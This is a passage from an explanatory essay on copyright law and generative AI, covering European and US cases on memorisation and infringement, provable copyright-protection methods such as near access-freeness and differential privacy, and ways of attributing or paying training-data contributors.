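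Recognition also matters in ordinary copyright cases. In two cases about furniture design, *Mio* and *konektra* (2025), the Court held that infringement depends on whether the defendant took creative elements of the work in a recognizable form, and that a similar overall impression isn't enough. Recombination tends to make each source harder to recognize, so it weakens infringement claims over AI outputs in Europe too.

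*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, says Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its articles. The court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the chatbot's text as partly identical to the publisher's page. Gemini can retrieve web pages while it answers, and those pages are easier to trace than training data.

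Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered an opinion on November 3, 2026, which the Court summarizes in a press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Szpunar argues that a press publisher's right covers the way an article is written, not the facts in it. In his view, whether a chatbot's answer infringes depends partly on whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer only reports facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original.

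Suppose a chatbot lawfully retrieves ten articles and answers a question with one fact from each. A reader may have no reason to open any of the articles. Under Szpunar's test, the answer would probably not infringe, because it takes no recognizable expression from any of them. Szpunar acknowledges the publishers' complaint that such summaries may replace their articles and threaten their survival, but writes that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of the consequences of AI (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

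The judges don't have to follow his advice. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, has urged them to be cautious, partly because the facts of the case are unclear.

### Two hundred words from one essay, or five from each of 200

Imagine two 1,000-word AI outputs that draw on 2,000-word essays, each by a different author. The first output contains 200 consecutive words from one essay, and its other 800 words are new. The second consists entirely of five-word phrases, each from a different essay.

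| | 200 words from one essay | 5 words from each of 200 essays |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the output that comes from essays | 20% | 100% |
| Most words taken from any one essay | 200 (10% of the essay) | 5 (0.25% of the essay) |
| Number of possible claims | 1 | 200 |
| Likely result in the US | Infringes, unless the use is fair | Each taking is trivial or unprotected |
| Likely result in the EU | Infringes if the passage is original and no exception applies | Infringes only if one of the phrases is original by itself |

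The second output takes five times as many words and adds only the order of the phrases, yet the claims against it are far weaker.

Copying even a few hundred words from a long work can infringe copyright. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine had quoted about 300 words from the 200,000-word manuscript of former president Gerald Ford's memoir. The quotations made up at least 13% of the magazine's article. The US Supreme Court ruled that this was not fair use, partly because the book had not yet been published and the magazine had chosen some of its most important passages.

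Courts judge infringement work by work because each owner has rights only in their own work. The US Copyright Act gives the owner the right "to reproduce the copyrighted work", and an essayist can't collect damages for words that somebody else wrote. If the 200 essayists sued together in a class action, the court would still have 200 claims about five words each. Joining the claims makes them cheaper to bring but doesn't turn a trivial taking into an infringement.

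No established doctrine in the US or the EU adds up small takings from unrelated works by different owners. The result could change if the sources belonged together because, as with Shapley values, it depends on what counts as one source. A court might treat 200 instalments of one serial as a single work, as in the *Seinfeld* case. If the 200 essays came from one anthology and the output also copied an original selection and order, the editor might have a claim.

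One argument for a broader rule is that the 200 essayists together wrote every phrase in the output, yet none of them has a legal remedy. Another is that a developer whose model takes a little from many people may cause as much total harm as one whose model takes a lot from one person.

But people also use phrases that appear in other people's writing, as Lu and colleagues found for published novels. A rule that added up all such matches would make most novelists infringers, including many who had never read the matching documents. It would also be hard to decide who should be able to sue, and for how much.

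### Does an unattributable output disprove access?

Dai and Gifford suggest that if removing any one person's work barely changes an image, this "ostensibly" refutes access, which helps developers who train on enough works avoid copyright protection. They cite a guide to *NEC v. Intel* (1989), a dispute over microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor.

NEC couldn't deny access to Intel's microcode, because the engineer who wrote NEC's own version had studied it. But NEC had also used a clean room, meaning that it hired a programmer who had never seen Intel's microcode to write a new version for the same kind of chip. The new version resembled Intel's in many of the same places as NEC's did, which the judge took as strong evidence that the similarities came from the demands of the hardware.

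Access depends on whether the developer had an opportunity to copy the work. If a training record lists the work, the developer had that opportunity, regardless of what the model would have produced without the work. Taken literally, Dai and Gifford's suggestion is therefore wrong whenever such a record exists.

Developers have a better argument if they dispute that the output copied the work, rather than disputing access. Suppose an artist sues over a picture that resembles one of theirs. If the model produces nearly the same picture without any of the artist's work, the resemblance is weaker evidence that the output drew on it. This argument is most useful against a plaintiff who has little other evidence.

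The artist's best reply is that a source can matter even if it wasn't necessary. A model that reproduces a poem copies it, even if a second anthology in the training data would have supplied the same words. Other people's copies of the artist's pictures may also remain in the data, and copying from a copy can still infringe.

A true clean room would exclude the work and every copy, excerpt and close imitation of it from the training data. If the model still produced the same picture, the similarities would probably come from features that many pictures share, which copyright often doesn't protect. Dai and Gifford's artist experiments don't meet this standard, and most commercial generators lack the special design that made those experiments practical.

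Neither side's argument about the output affects a claim over training, because the developer copied the files before the model produced anything. But a claimant needs evidence of that copying. In *Like Company*, Szpunar found no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. In *Kadrey*, by contrast, the parties knew that the authors' books were in Meta's training data.

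Dai told Semafor, "We might have to rethink what intellectual property means." Legislators may well want to, but courts can deal with access under the existing rules.

### When the model is itself a copy

A model that stores a work may be an unlawful copy even if nobody ever extracts the work. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on this within a week of each other in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs, which users could obtain with simple prompts. It held that both the stored lyrics and the outputs were infringing reproductions.

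In *Getty*, the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The judgment includes a statement that a single training image has "only a limited impact" on the network's parameters. That is usually true, but a model can still memorize particular images even if the average image has little effect. Lemley and Cooper point out that the two courts also considered different kinds of model and different evidence.

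No US court had decided whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on when Lemley and Cooper wrote. The Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed", meaning held in a form stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper say this definition can't settle much by itself, because read literally it counts a work as fixed only if the author authorized fixing it, so no copy could infringe. Courts ignore this problem. Lemley and Cooper expect them to take a practical approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort.

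Lemley and Cooper's experiments with Llama 3.1 70B give examples from both ends of the range. Given a short piece of the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model produced a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book every time. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy of the book. They also tried *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The model named the main character, who wasn't mentioned in the prompt, but otherwise made up its own story. Although the book was in the training data, they think the model doesn't contain a copy of it in any meaningful legal sense.

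The hard cases are works that the model reproduces only occasionally. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the model probably doesn't contain a copy of a passage that it produces, on average, once in 1,000 attempts. They compare the model with Microsoft Word, which can produce any novel but doesn't contain them all.

They also give reasons to doubt the comparison. A user of Word has to supply the novel, while the model supplies the passage itself. If the passage appears once in 1,000 outputs, each of the other 999 might have had a probability of only one in 100 million, which makes the passage 100,000 times more likely than any of them. In that case, a program that looks for the model's most likely continuation may find the passage every time. Whether a model contains a copy could therefore change when researchers invent a better way to extract text, even if the model stays the same.

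A model can infringe even if it stores only part of a work, as long as that part is protected and more than trivial. Many models have memorized the standard copyright notice that appears in thousands of books, but Lemley and Cooper say this wouldn't infringe. It would presumably make no difference whether a model learned a protected passage from one file or from many near-copies, since it has stored the author's expression either way. Small fragments of many books would be harder to sue over, because a court would consider each book separately.

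If a model contains a copy, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper observe that this exposes developers who publish their models to more liability than developers who keep them private, and consider this bad policy. A court could also order a developer to destroy the model. The developer might argue that the copy is trivial because nobody can extract it in practice, or that storing it is fair use.

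Haviv and colleagues argue that the law already separates memorization from infringement. Lemley and Cooper sympathize with this as policy but doubt that it describes current US law.

### Training and market dilution

A developer who trains on a book usually copies all of it, so the taking is not small. These cases therefore depend on whether an exception to copyright applies. EU law lets people copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right. Verfassungsblog (2025) described a continuing debate over whether this exception covers generative AI. Szpunar thinks it generally does, though he warns that some of his views on training are provisional.

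In the United States, courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount used and the effect on the work's market. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, two judges in the same California court ruled days apart in June 2025 that training was fair use, but they disagreed about the effect on the market. A Delaware judge had earlier rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Lemley and Cooper attribute this mainly to Ross's use of Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool.

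In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria considered a theory called market dilution. A model trained on books can help people produce an enormous number of new ones, which may reduce human authors' sales even if none of the new books copies an existing one. Chhabria thought this argument would often defeat fair use, but the 13 authors who sued Meta had offered almost no evidence for it, so they lost.

Judge William Alsup rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing works. The US Copyright Office has supported the dilution theory. Lemley and Cooper reply that the theory "is not the law". They cite *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), in which an appeals court accepted that a lawful competitor could cost Sony some PlayStation console sales.

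The market dilution theory would help authors whose contributions are blended with many others, because they wouldn't need to trace any output to their own books. It considers the combined market effect of many outputs, each of which may be lawful. But each author still has to show harm to the market for their own work, and some kinds of writing are easier to replace than others. Chhabria suggested that large numbers of AI books might harm the market for ordinary romance and spy novels more than the market for famous authors' work.

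A developer could also argue that copying one author's novel didn't cause the flood of AI-written novels, because the model would be just as good at writing novels without it in the training data. The author could answer with *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), in which the Supreme Court said that judges should also consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. A judge who followed this approach could consider what happens to the market when developers copy novels in general, even if leaving out any one of them would make no difference.

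## Can a mathematical guarantee against copying hold when sources overlap?

Courts decide whether an output infringes after someone complains. A developer would rather know in advance that a model is unlikely to copy, even if its training data contain copyrighted works. In 2023, three Harvard researchers proposed a mathematical condition for this, which others have since criticized and built on. The condition's main weakness is that the same expression often appears in more than one training document.

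### Near access-freeness

US plaintiffs usually prove copying by showing access and similarity. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turn access into a comparison between two models. For each copyrighted work $C$ there is a "safe" model, which trained without access to $C$. The developer's model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$ and every work $C$,

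$$\max_y \,\log_2 \frac{p(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x)} \le k$$

The maximum covers every output $y$ that $p$ can produce. Since the limit holds for the largest ratio, it holds for all of them, and undoing the logarithm gives

$$p(y\mid x) \le 2^k \cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x)$$

Adding this up over all outputs substantially similar to $C$ limits the probability of producing any of them. The model can therefore train on $C$, as long as a model trained without $C$ would almost never produce it.

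Suppose the safe model gives each of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 1/4. The whole passage then has a probability of $2^{-100}$. If $k$ is 10, the developer's model produces it with a probability of at most $2^{-90}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-28}$.

A safe model can also produce $C$ when the user pastes it into the prompt and asks for it back, and the bound then allows the developer's model to do the same. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable because people don't blame a word processor for what users paste into it.

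Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive. The researchers instead split the data in two and train one model on each half. If a work appears in only one half, the other half's model is safe for it. They then combine the models $q_1$ and $q_2$ by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each output:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

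Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose $q_1$ outputs one poem half the time, $q_2$ outputs a different poem half the time, and they otherwise behave identically. Neither outputs the other's poem, so taking the minimum removes both poems and keeps what the models have in common. Here $Z$ is 1/2 and $k$ is 1.

The researchers tested a related method on CIFAR-10 photographs. They added enough copies of two extra pictures to make up about 2% of the data, and the ordinary model often reproduced them. Rejecting outputs above a threshold of $k = 500$ removed 3.5% of the model's pictures, and none of 2,000 pictures from the filtered model copied either extra picture. This threshold allows a factor of $2^{500}$, but the researchers estimate that a typical picture of this kind has a probability of about $2^{-7680}$, so the bound on an exact copy is still below $2^{-7000}$.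 They had put all the copies of each extra picture in the same half of the data.

### When near-copies stay in the data

Suppose the developer removes $C$ but misses some near-copies, and the safe model gives the passage a probability of 0.2. With $k = 10$, the bound is

$$2^{10} \times 0.2 = 204.8$$

The bound is above 1, the highest possible probability, so it rules nothing out. Even at $k = 3$, the bound is 1.6. At $k = 0$, the two models are identical, and both still produce the passage a fifth of the time.

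Splitting the data has the same problem. If each half contains a near-copy of the same copyrighted poem, both models may output the poem half the time, and taking the minimum of their probabilities does not remove it. If the models are otherwise alike, $k$ is 0, the best possible score, even though the combined model still outputs the poem half the time.

This could easily happen in practice. Liu and colleagues retrained models on data without exact copies of some passages the models had memorized. The retrained models were "safe" in a narrow sense, but they could still complete many of those passages.

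Vyas and colleagues recognize the problem. Their basic method assumes that each copyrighted work appears in only one training item. If a work appears in up to $m$ items, they split the data into $m+1$ parts, so that at least one part does not contain it. For a passage with forty copies, this means 41 models, each trained on about 2.4% of the data. The developer could instead group related items and keep each group in one part, but would first have to find all the related items. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) describes a later method that combines two language models and similarly assumes that their training sets share no copyrighted material.

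The guarantee also faces a legal objection. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) quotes the scholars Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who point out that people who copy a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, agrees, and thinks near access-freeness can help only by making similar outputs rare, because the developer did have access to the work.

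### Small pieces from many works

An output assembled from small pieces can pass the test. In the 1,000-word text made of five-word phrases from 200 essays, suppose each essay makes its own phrase 1,000 times likelier. A safe model trained without one of the essays still has the other 199, so it is only 1,000 times less likely to produce the whole text. That is within the limit of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and the same holds for all 200 comparisons. But a model trained without any of the essays would be $1{,}000^{200}$, or $10^{600}$, times less likely to produce the text.

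The test arguably gives the right answer, since copyright protects particular works and nobody had more than five words copied. Vyas and colleagues define $C$ as a single work rather than an artist's whole output, because an image influenced by everything an artist made, but not by any one piece, takes only the style. They also suggest that ten pages of output might acceptably include 100 scattered words from a copyrighted source. That is more permissive than US law, since the court in the *Seinfeld* case added up scattered fragments of the same work.

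But the text depends almost entirely on the 200 essays together, and comparisons that remove one essay at a time can't detect this. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, the economists Liang and Lu (2026) later proposed that an output should infringe a work if the model could not have generated the output without that work in its training data. They prove that a group of works can have a claim to an output when none of its members does, for example when two works are redundant with each other.

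Their rule has no equivalent of $k$, so it can also be much stricter than near access-freeness. The splice generator, one of the generators they analyse, can make anything whose features each appear in some existing work. If each of the 200 phrases appears in only one essay, the generator can't make the text if any one of those essays is removed, so the text infringes all 200. Under near access-freeness with $k = 10$, it infringes none. Liang and Lu offer their rule as an addition to existing copyright law.

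They also ask what happens as the number of works grows. In the simplest version, works are points on a line, and the generator can make anything between the lowest and the highest. With works at 0, 1, 6, 9 and 10, it can make anything from 0 to 10. Without the work at 10, it can't make anything above 9, and without the work at 0, it can't make anything below 1. The outputs that need no particular work run from 1 to 9, or 80% of the total.

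Liang and Lu prove that this share approaches 100% as works accumulate, provided extreme works are rare enough. It may not if new breakthroughs keep far exceeding everything before them. This resembles attribution decay, with an exception for very original works. The proof covers generators that can blend works smoothly, but not those that only splice them. Liang and Lu expect the same result for groups of limited size, and leave open what happens when groups grow with the collection.

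### How a near access-free model can copy verbatim

Near access-freeness can also fail to prevent copying when sources don't overlap. Cohen proves that a model can meet this guarantee and still reproduce its training data word for word, even if every work appears only once.

One proof uses a training method that files each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. When a user types the description, the model returns the work. Cohen's example is a request for rhyming advice about making one's way in life, which returns Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

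In the two-halves method, the model trained on the book returns it with certainty, so it gives every other text a probability of 0. The other model was not trained on the book, but it gives every possible text a nonzero probability, say $2^{-100}$ for the book. The minimum of the two probabilities is therefore 0 for every text except the book. Once these minimums are rescaled to add up to 1, the combined model returns the book every time.

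This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their method allows $k$ to vary with the prompt. For this prompt $k$ is 100, so the bound is $2^{100} \times 2^{-100} = 1$.

Even if $k$ is fixed for all prompts, information can leak over many prompts. In Cohen's second proof, the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, while the developer's model slightly biases each coin to encode one bit of its training data. With $k = 0.1$, the chance of heads can rise to 53.6% or fall to 46.4%. One answer reveals almost nothing, but about 1,900 answers to the same prompt would reveal the bit with 99.9% reliability. Repeating this across prompts could eventually leak the whole training set.

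Cohen designed both models to fail, and accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. But he also describes some experimental evidence of the weakness, from tests by Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi on an image generator with this kind of protection. In one case, a single attempt with a picture's original caption produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time, and repeated attempts raised this to 13.64%. Cohen notes that the researchers had changed the protection method in a way that may matter.

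### Protecting users who would not have copied

Cohen's alternative covers everything a person does with the model, including repeated prompts and later editing. It is named after clean rooms like the one in *NEC v. Intel*.

A clean room for a work $C$ is a model retrained on the data without $C$ or anything derived from it. A person is "$\beta$-blameless" if, using this model the same way they use the real one, they would have at most a $\beta$ chance of producing something substantially similar to $C$, or to any copyrighted work that was never in the data. This must be true for every choice of $C$, whatever the person already knows. A training method provides clean-room protection if every $\beta$-blameless person also has at most a small chance, $\kappa$, of copying any copyrighted work with the real model.

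The definition protects a user who asks for rhyming advice and receives a Dr. Seuss book, because they would be very unlikely to get that book in the clean room, but it doesn't protect someone who pastes in a chapter and asks for it back, since they would copy in the clean room too.

### Differential privacy

Cohen shows that developers can provide this protection with differential privacy, a standard that researchers invented for personal data. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one item, and any set $S$ of possible models,

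$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually meet the condition by adding random noise during training. The limit applies to the trained model itself, so it covers anything people do with the model, however many prompts they use. Near access-freeness limits only the outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could satisfy it even if its parameters encoded the entire training set.

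To connect this with copyright, Cohen requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. Building the clean room for $C$ then removes at most one item, so the real and clean-room datasets differ by no more than differential privacy covers. A blameless person's chance of copying $C$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}\beta+\delta$. Adding this up over the $N$ copyrighted works represented in the data, and adding $\beta$ for all the others, gives

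$$\kappa = (e^{\varepsilon}N+1)\,\beta + N\delta$$

Cohen compares someone writing a wedding toast, who might accept a 10% risk of copying, with Stephen King, who might accept one in a billion. If $\varepsilon$ is 5, $N$ is 200,000 and $\delta$ is negligible, the formula requires a $\beta$ of about $3\times10^{-9}$ for the toast and $3\times10^{-17}$ for King. (Cohen gives $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-15}$, which are less strict than his formula requires.) He guesses that a conscientious person could achieve a $\beta$ between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$. So the guarantee may be just enough for the toast, but King would have to write without the model.

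The protection weakens very quickly when sources overlap. If forty items contain the same passage, the clean room removes all forty, so the inequality has to be applied forty times. Even with $\delta = 0$, the factor $e^{5}$, about 148, becomes $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$.

The same arithmetic lets a private model learn common facts. If forty documents give the lighthouse's date, the model can learn it without depending much on any one of them. The memoir's phrase about the oar appears only once, so the model could learn very little of it.

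### Is one item per work realistic?

A golden dataset is much harder to build than a deduplicated one. It could include the *Abbey Road* album cover or one parody of it, but not both, even if the two pictures share few pixels. It could include any number of *Mona Lisa* parodies, provided they don't also share newer copyrighted material. Somebody has to decide which works derive from which, and this can depend on works outside the dataset.

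Cohen considers this hopeless for the data that developers use to train a large model from scratch. He thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, perhaps using newly commissioned works or suppliers who record what each item derives from. That could be enough for fine-tuning, but the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data. If the original model had already memorized a novel, removing items from the fine-tuning data would not undo that.

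The other condition is just as hard to check, because people can't measure their own $\beta$. Cohen admits he has no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, except that they seem to do it every day. So he also proposes a simpler rule for who should pay when copying happens. The model's provider would pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts could inspect to find out.

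*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) compares differential privacy with near access-freeness. It also argues, in a criticism Cohen quotes, that such methods in general are too strict, because they also restrict the use of ideas, public-domain works and material that people may lawfully copy, and too lenient, because they fail when one work's expression appears in many others. Cohen accepts both points but replies that a guarantee that is too strict can still prevent infringement, while one that is too lenient cannot, and that the requirement for golden data is meant to deal with leniency.

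### One safe model for every work

Developers can avoid sorting works into separate groups by using a single safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with an ordinary one, token by token. The ordinary model has more freedom where the two agree, but when they differ sharply, as they often do when the ordinary model is reproducing memorized text, the method moves the probabilities towards the safe model. It limits the total divergence from the safe model over the passage, carries unused allowance forward, and starts with a smaller allowance if the prompt itself looks memorized.

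The researchers tested this on 16 copyrighted novels, using Llama 3.1 70B and a safe model of their own with 1.8 billion parameters. They considered only settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models. At best, 53% of the combined model's claims in short biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. Text generation was about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone.

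The formal guarantee is weaker than the measurements suggest, because He and colleagues mainly limit the average divergence over all outputs, not the maximum. An average limit of 10 bits would by itself let a model produce the $2^{-100}$ passage about 10% of the time, provided it otherwise behaved like the safe model. Limiting the divergence at each token as well makes this harder, but the per-token allowances add up. At 0.5 per token, near the low end of the range they tested, a 200-token passage has a total allowance of 100, enough to cancel the whole factor of $2^{-100}$.

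This method does restrict copying spread over many works. A safe model trained only on openly licensed text would have none of the 200 essays in its training data, so the comparison measures the effect of removing all of them at once, and the assembled text would far exceed a limit of 10. For the same reason, it also restricts harmless content that only the ordinary model has learned, such as facts that don't appear in the openly licensed text.

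He and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't certify that an output is lawful, and that it depends on the safe model being free of copyrighted material. An open licence doesn't ensure this because, as Cohen points out, even a properly licensed adaptation can teach a model protected expression from the original. If many openly licensed articles quote the same line from a novel, the safe model could also become likely to produce that line, and the method would then do little to suppress it.

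## Can contributors be credited or paid when no single one is decisive?

Guarantees such as differential privacy keep the effect of any one training item small. A small effect is a problem for people who want credit or payment, because a contributor whose removal changes almost nothing has little basis for a claim. Some researchers therefore measure the combined influence of larger groups of works, such as everything in one artistic style. Others measure contributions to one part of an output, such as a single character in a picture. Contributors can also be paid without anyone measuring their influence.

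### Unlearning a whole group

The direct way to measure a group's effect is to retrain the model without it. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) instead uses unlearning, a short period of extra training that makes a finished model behave roughly as though it had never been trained on the group. It needs one such model per group, which can then be reused for any number of pictures.

In the extra training, the researchers train the model to treat noisy pictures from the unwanted group as noisy versions of the most similar pictures outside it. For all other pictures, they penalize any change from the original model's predictions. Models that follow text prompts need one more step, because prompts describing the unwanted style still have to produce something. For example, the researchers might train the model to answer a request for an abstract seascape as it would have answered a request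 for a sketched one.

The score of group $k$ for a generated picture $x$ is

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\theta)-\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\theta_{-k})$$

where $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta_{-k}$ is the model that has unlearned the group. The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is a stand-in for the logarithm of the picture's probability, which is expensive to calculate. A high score means that the picture became much less likely.

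To test this, Murata and colleagues trained ten models from scratch, each without one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, such as horses or trucks. For 2,048 generated pictures, they checked how often each method named the same most influential class as retraining did:

| Method | Agreement on top class | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours |
| Influence scores of single pictures, averaged by class | 71.6% | 35 hours |
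| Similarity to the pictures in each class | 66.2% | Under a minute |
| Retraining | – | 208 hours |

GUDA's main advantage over averaged influence scores is speed. Its ranking of all ten classes had a correlation of only 0.27 with the ranking from retraining, so it is much better for identifying the largest contributor than for dividing a payment among all of them. The retraining test is also uncertain. When the researchers replaced the ELBO with a closer estimate of each picture's probability, the test's top class stayed the same for only 68% of the pictures.

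GUDA was also tested on a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles, 16 of which were used in the test. It picked the same top style as retraining for 45.6% of the pictures, compared with 33.8% for similarity and about 6% for guessing. Retraining here meant repeating the fine-tuning without one style. Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a huge collection of web images, so the comparison can't measure how much a style contributed to that earlier training.

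### Estimating each contributor's share

Exact Shapley values require a model for every subset of contributors. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a separate model for each subset. It requires each contributor to have a label that appears in the prompts, such as an artist's name. To imitate a model trained on only 100 of 258 artists, it takes the model trained on all 258 and generates pictures using only the prompts that name those 100.

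They then score the collection of pictures for a property such as quality or variety. After repeating this for several hundred subsets, they fit a set of decision trees that predict the score from the contributors present. Shapley values are easy to calculate exactly for decision trees.

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 5,000 Post-Impressionist paintings by 258 artists and estimated each artist's share of the model's average score from a program that rates how attractive pictures are. They then fine-tuned more models on random halves of the artists and checked whether adding up the artists' estimated shares predicted how those models would rank. The correlation for SurrogateSHAP was 0.39 in the table of results, although the text gives 0.44. The earlier Shapley method of Lin and colleagues reached 0.19, and leave-one-out effects were at about zero. On a set of small photographs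 in 20 classes, where the researchers fully retrained every model, SurrogateSHAP reached 0.80 for one measure of quality and 0.51 for another.

The shortcut can miss one artist's influence on pictures in another's style, which matters for recombination. SurrogateSHAP "removes" Gauguin, for example, by dropping the prompts that name him, but the model keeps whatever it learned from his work, including anything that improved its pictures in the manner of Van Gogh. Lu and colleagues assume that such effects are small. They also measure contributions to the model's overall quality, not to any particular picture. The highest-ranked artists tended to paint warm, atmospheric scenes, so a fund that used these shares would pay people partly for suiting the rating program.

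The method looks more useful for finding the source of a fault. Lu and colleagues studied an image generator for skin lesions that had learned a false association between melanoma and the patient's sex, with a correlation of 0.21. Using SurrogateSHAP, they traced most of the correlation to one of ten hospitals, whose pictures often contained dark hairs. When they trained the model without that hospital's pictures, the correlation fell almost to zero. When they instead removed the hospital whose patient records showed the strongest correlation between sex and melanoma, it fell only to 0.11.

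### One character or style at a time

The owner of a cartoon character cares whether a picture drew on the character, and much less about where the pencil shading came from. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, adapt influence functions to answer this narrower question:

1. They compare the model's predictions for two prompts, such as "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". The difference is the direction that makes a picture look more like Pikachu.
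2. They calculate the gradient that would strengthen this direction in the model.
3. For each training picture, they calculate the gradient that would make the model more likely to produce that picture.
4. They compare the two gradients, using an approximate Hessian as other influence methods do. A training picture scores highly if it pushes the model in the same direction as the concept.

Concept-TRAK scores training pictures separately for each feature of an output, such as its shape or colour. In the first test, a model trained on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles was asked for a red triangle. Of the ten training pictures with the highest scores for shape, 80% were triangles, and of the ten with the highest scores for colour, 90% were red. Two rival methods, which can only score the picture as a whole, returned only blue triangles. In a similar test with celebrity faces, Concept-TRAK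 found pictures with the right feature 97% of the time, compared with 67% for the best rival.

In a harder test, Park and colleagues hid pictures of a particular object among 100,000 web images. Across 48 generated pictures of the object, Concept-TRAK retrieved 95.5% of the hidden pictures in its top ten, compared with 4% for an earlier influence method. But they had taught the model the object by giving it a new word, without changing the network, so the network had never trained on the hidden pictures. The test therefore shows that Concept-TRAK can recognize an object, not that it can measure influence on training.

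None of these tests compares the scores with retraining. Park and colleagues say the usual retraining-based score doesn't apply to single concepts. In their tests, a training picture of a triangle counts as a correct answer because it shows a triangle, whether or not the model needed that picture. The character's owner can use Concept-TRAK to choose which training pictures to look at first, but its scores are not yet a sound basis for dividing money.

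### How regrouping changes the shares

Suppose four documents give the date of the lighthouse, and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it. One publisher owns two of the documents, and two other publishers own one each. If each publisher counts as one contributor, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the first publisher then registers its second document under a subsidiary, there are four contributors with 1/4 each, and the first publisher's total rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the documents and the model are the same.

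In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a shell company attack. They prove that splitting a group raises its expected total whenever the benefit of extra data levels off in a certain way, which is common in machine learning. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 30 logos from each of four brands. Splitting the Google and Sprite logos into sets of 20 and 10 gave each of those brands more credit than Vodafone for pictures of a Vodafone logo.

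Splitting can also reduce a contributor's total share. In the earlier example with documents A, B and C, where the model needs C and either A or B, someone who owns both A and B gets 1/2 of the credit as a single contributor but only 1/3 in total as two.

Lee and colleagues propose calculating a Shapley value for each document and adding up the values for each owner. The first publisher then gets 1/2 however it organizes its companies. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that meets the usual fairness conditions and keeps a group's value the same when others regroup their data. Owners can still gain by adding copies. If the first publisher posts a third page with the same date, its share rises to 3/5. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, but say that a general defence against copying is still an open problem.

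A group's score is also a poor measure of what each member contributed. Each style in the GUDA experiment had 400 training pictures, and a high score for Cubism could come from all 400 or from a few dozen. Murata and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test with 5% of the pictures deliberately filed under the wrong class, and agreement with retraining fell only from 72.7% to 67.3%. The method is robust to such mistakes, but this means the contributor of a horse picture filed under trucks would receive a share of the payment for trucks. GUDA also requires every picture to belong to exactly one group, so a Cubist painting of a dog can't count towards both Cubism and dogs.

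### Three ways to divide the money

A fund could pay people according to measured influence, resemblance to the outputs, or the size or past use of what they contributed:

| Basis | Whom it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measured influence | People whose work appears to have changed the output | Different methods give different answers |
| Similarity to the output | People whose work looks or sounds like the output | The model may not have needed that work |
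| Shared pool | People who contributed a lot, or whose work already sells | Payment has no connection to particular outputs |

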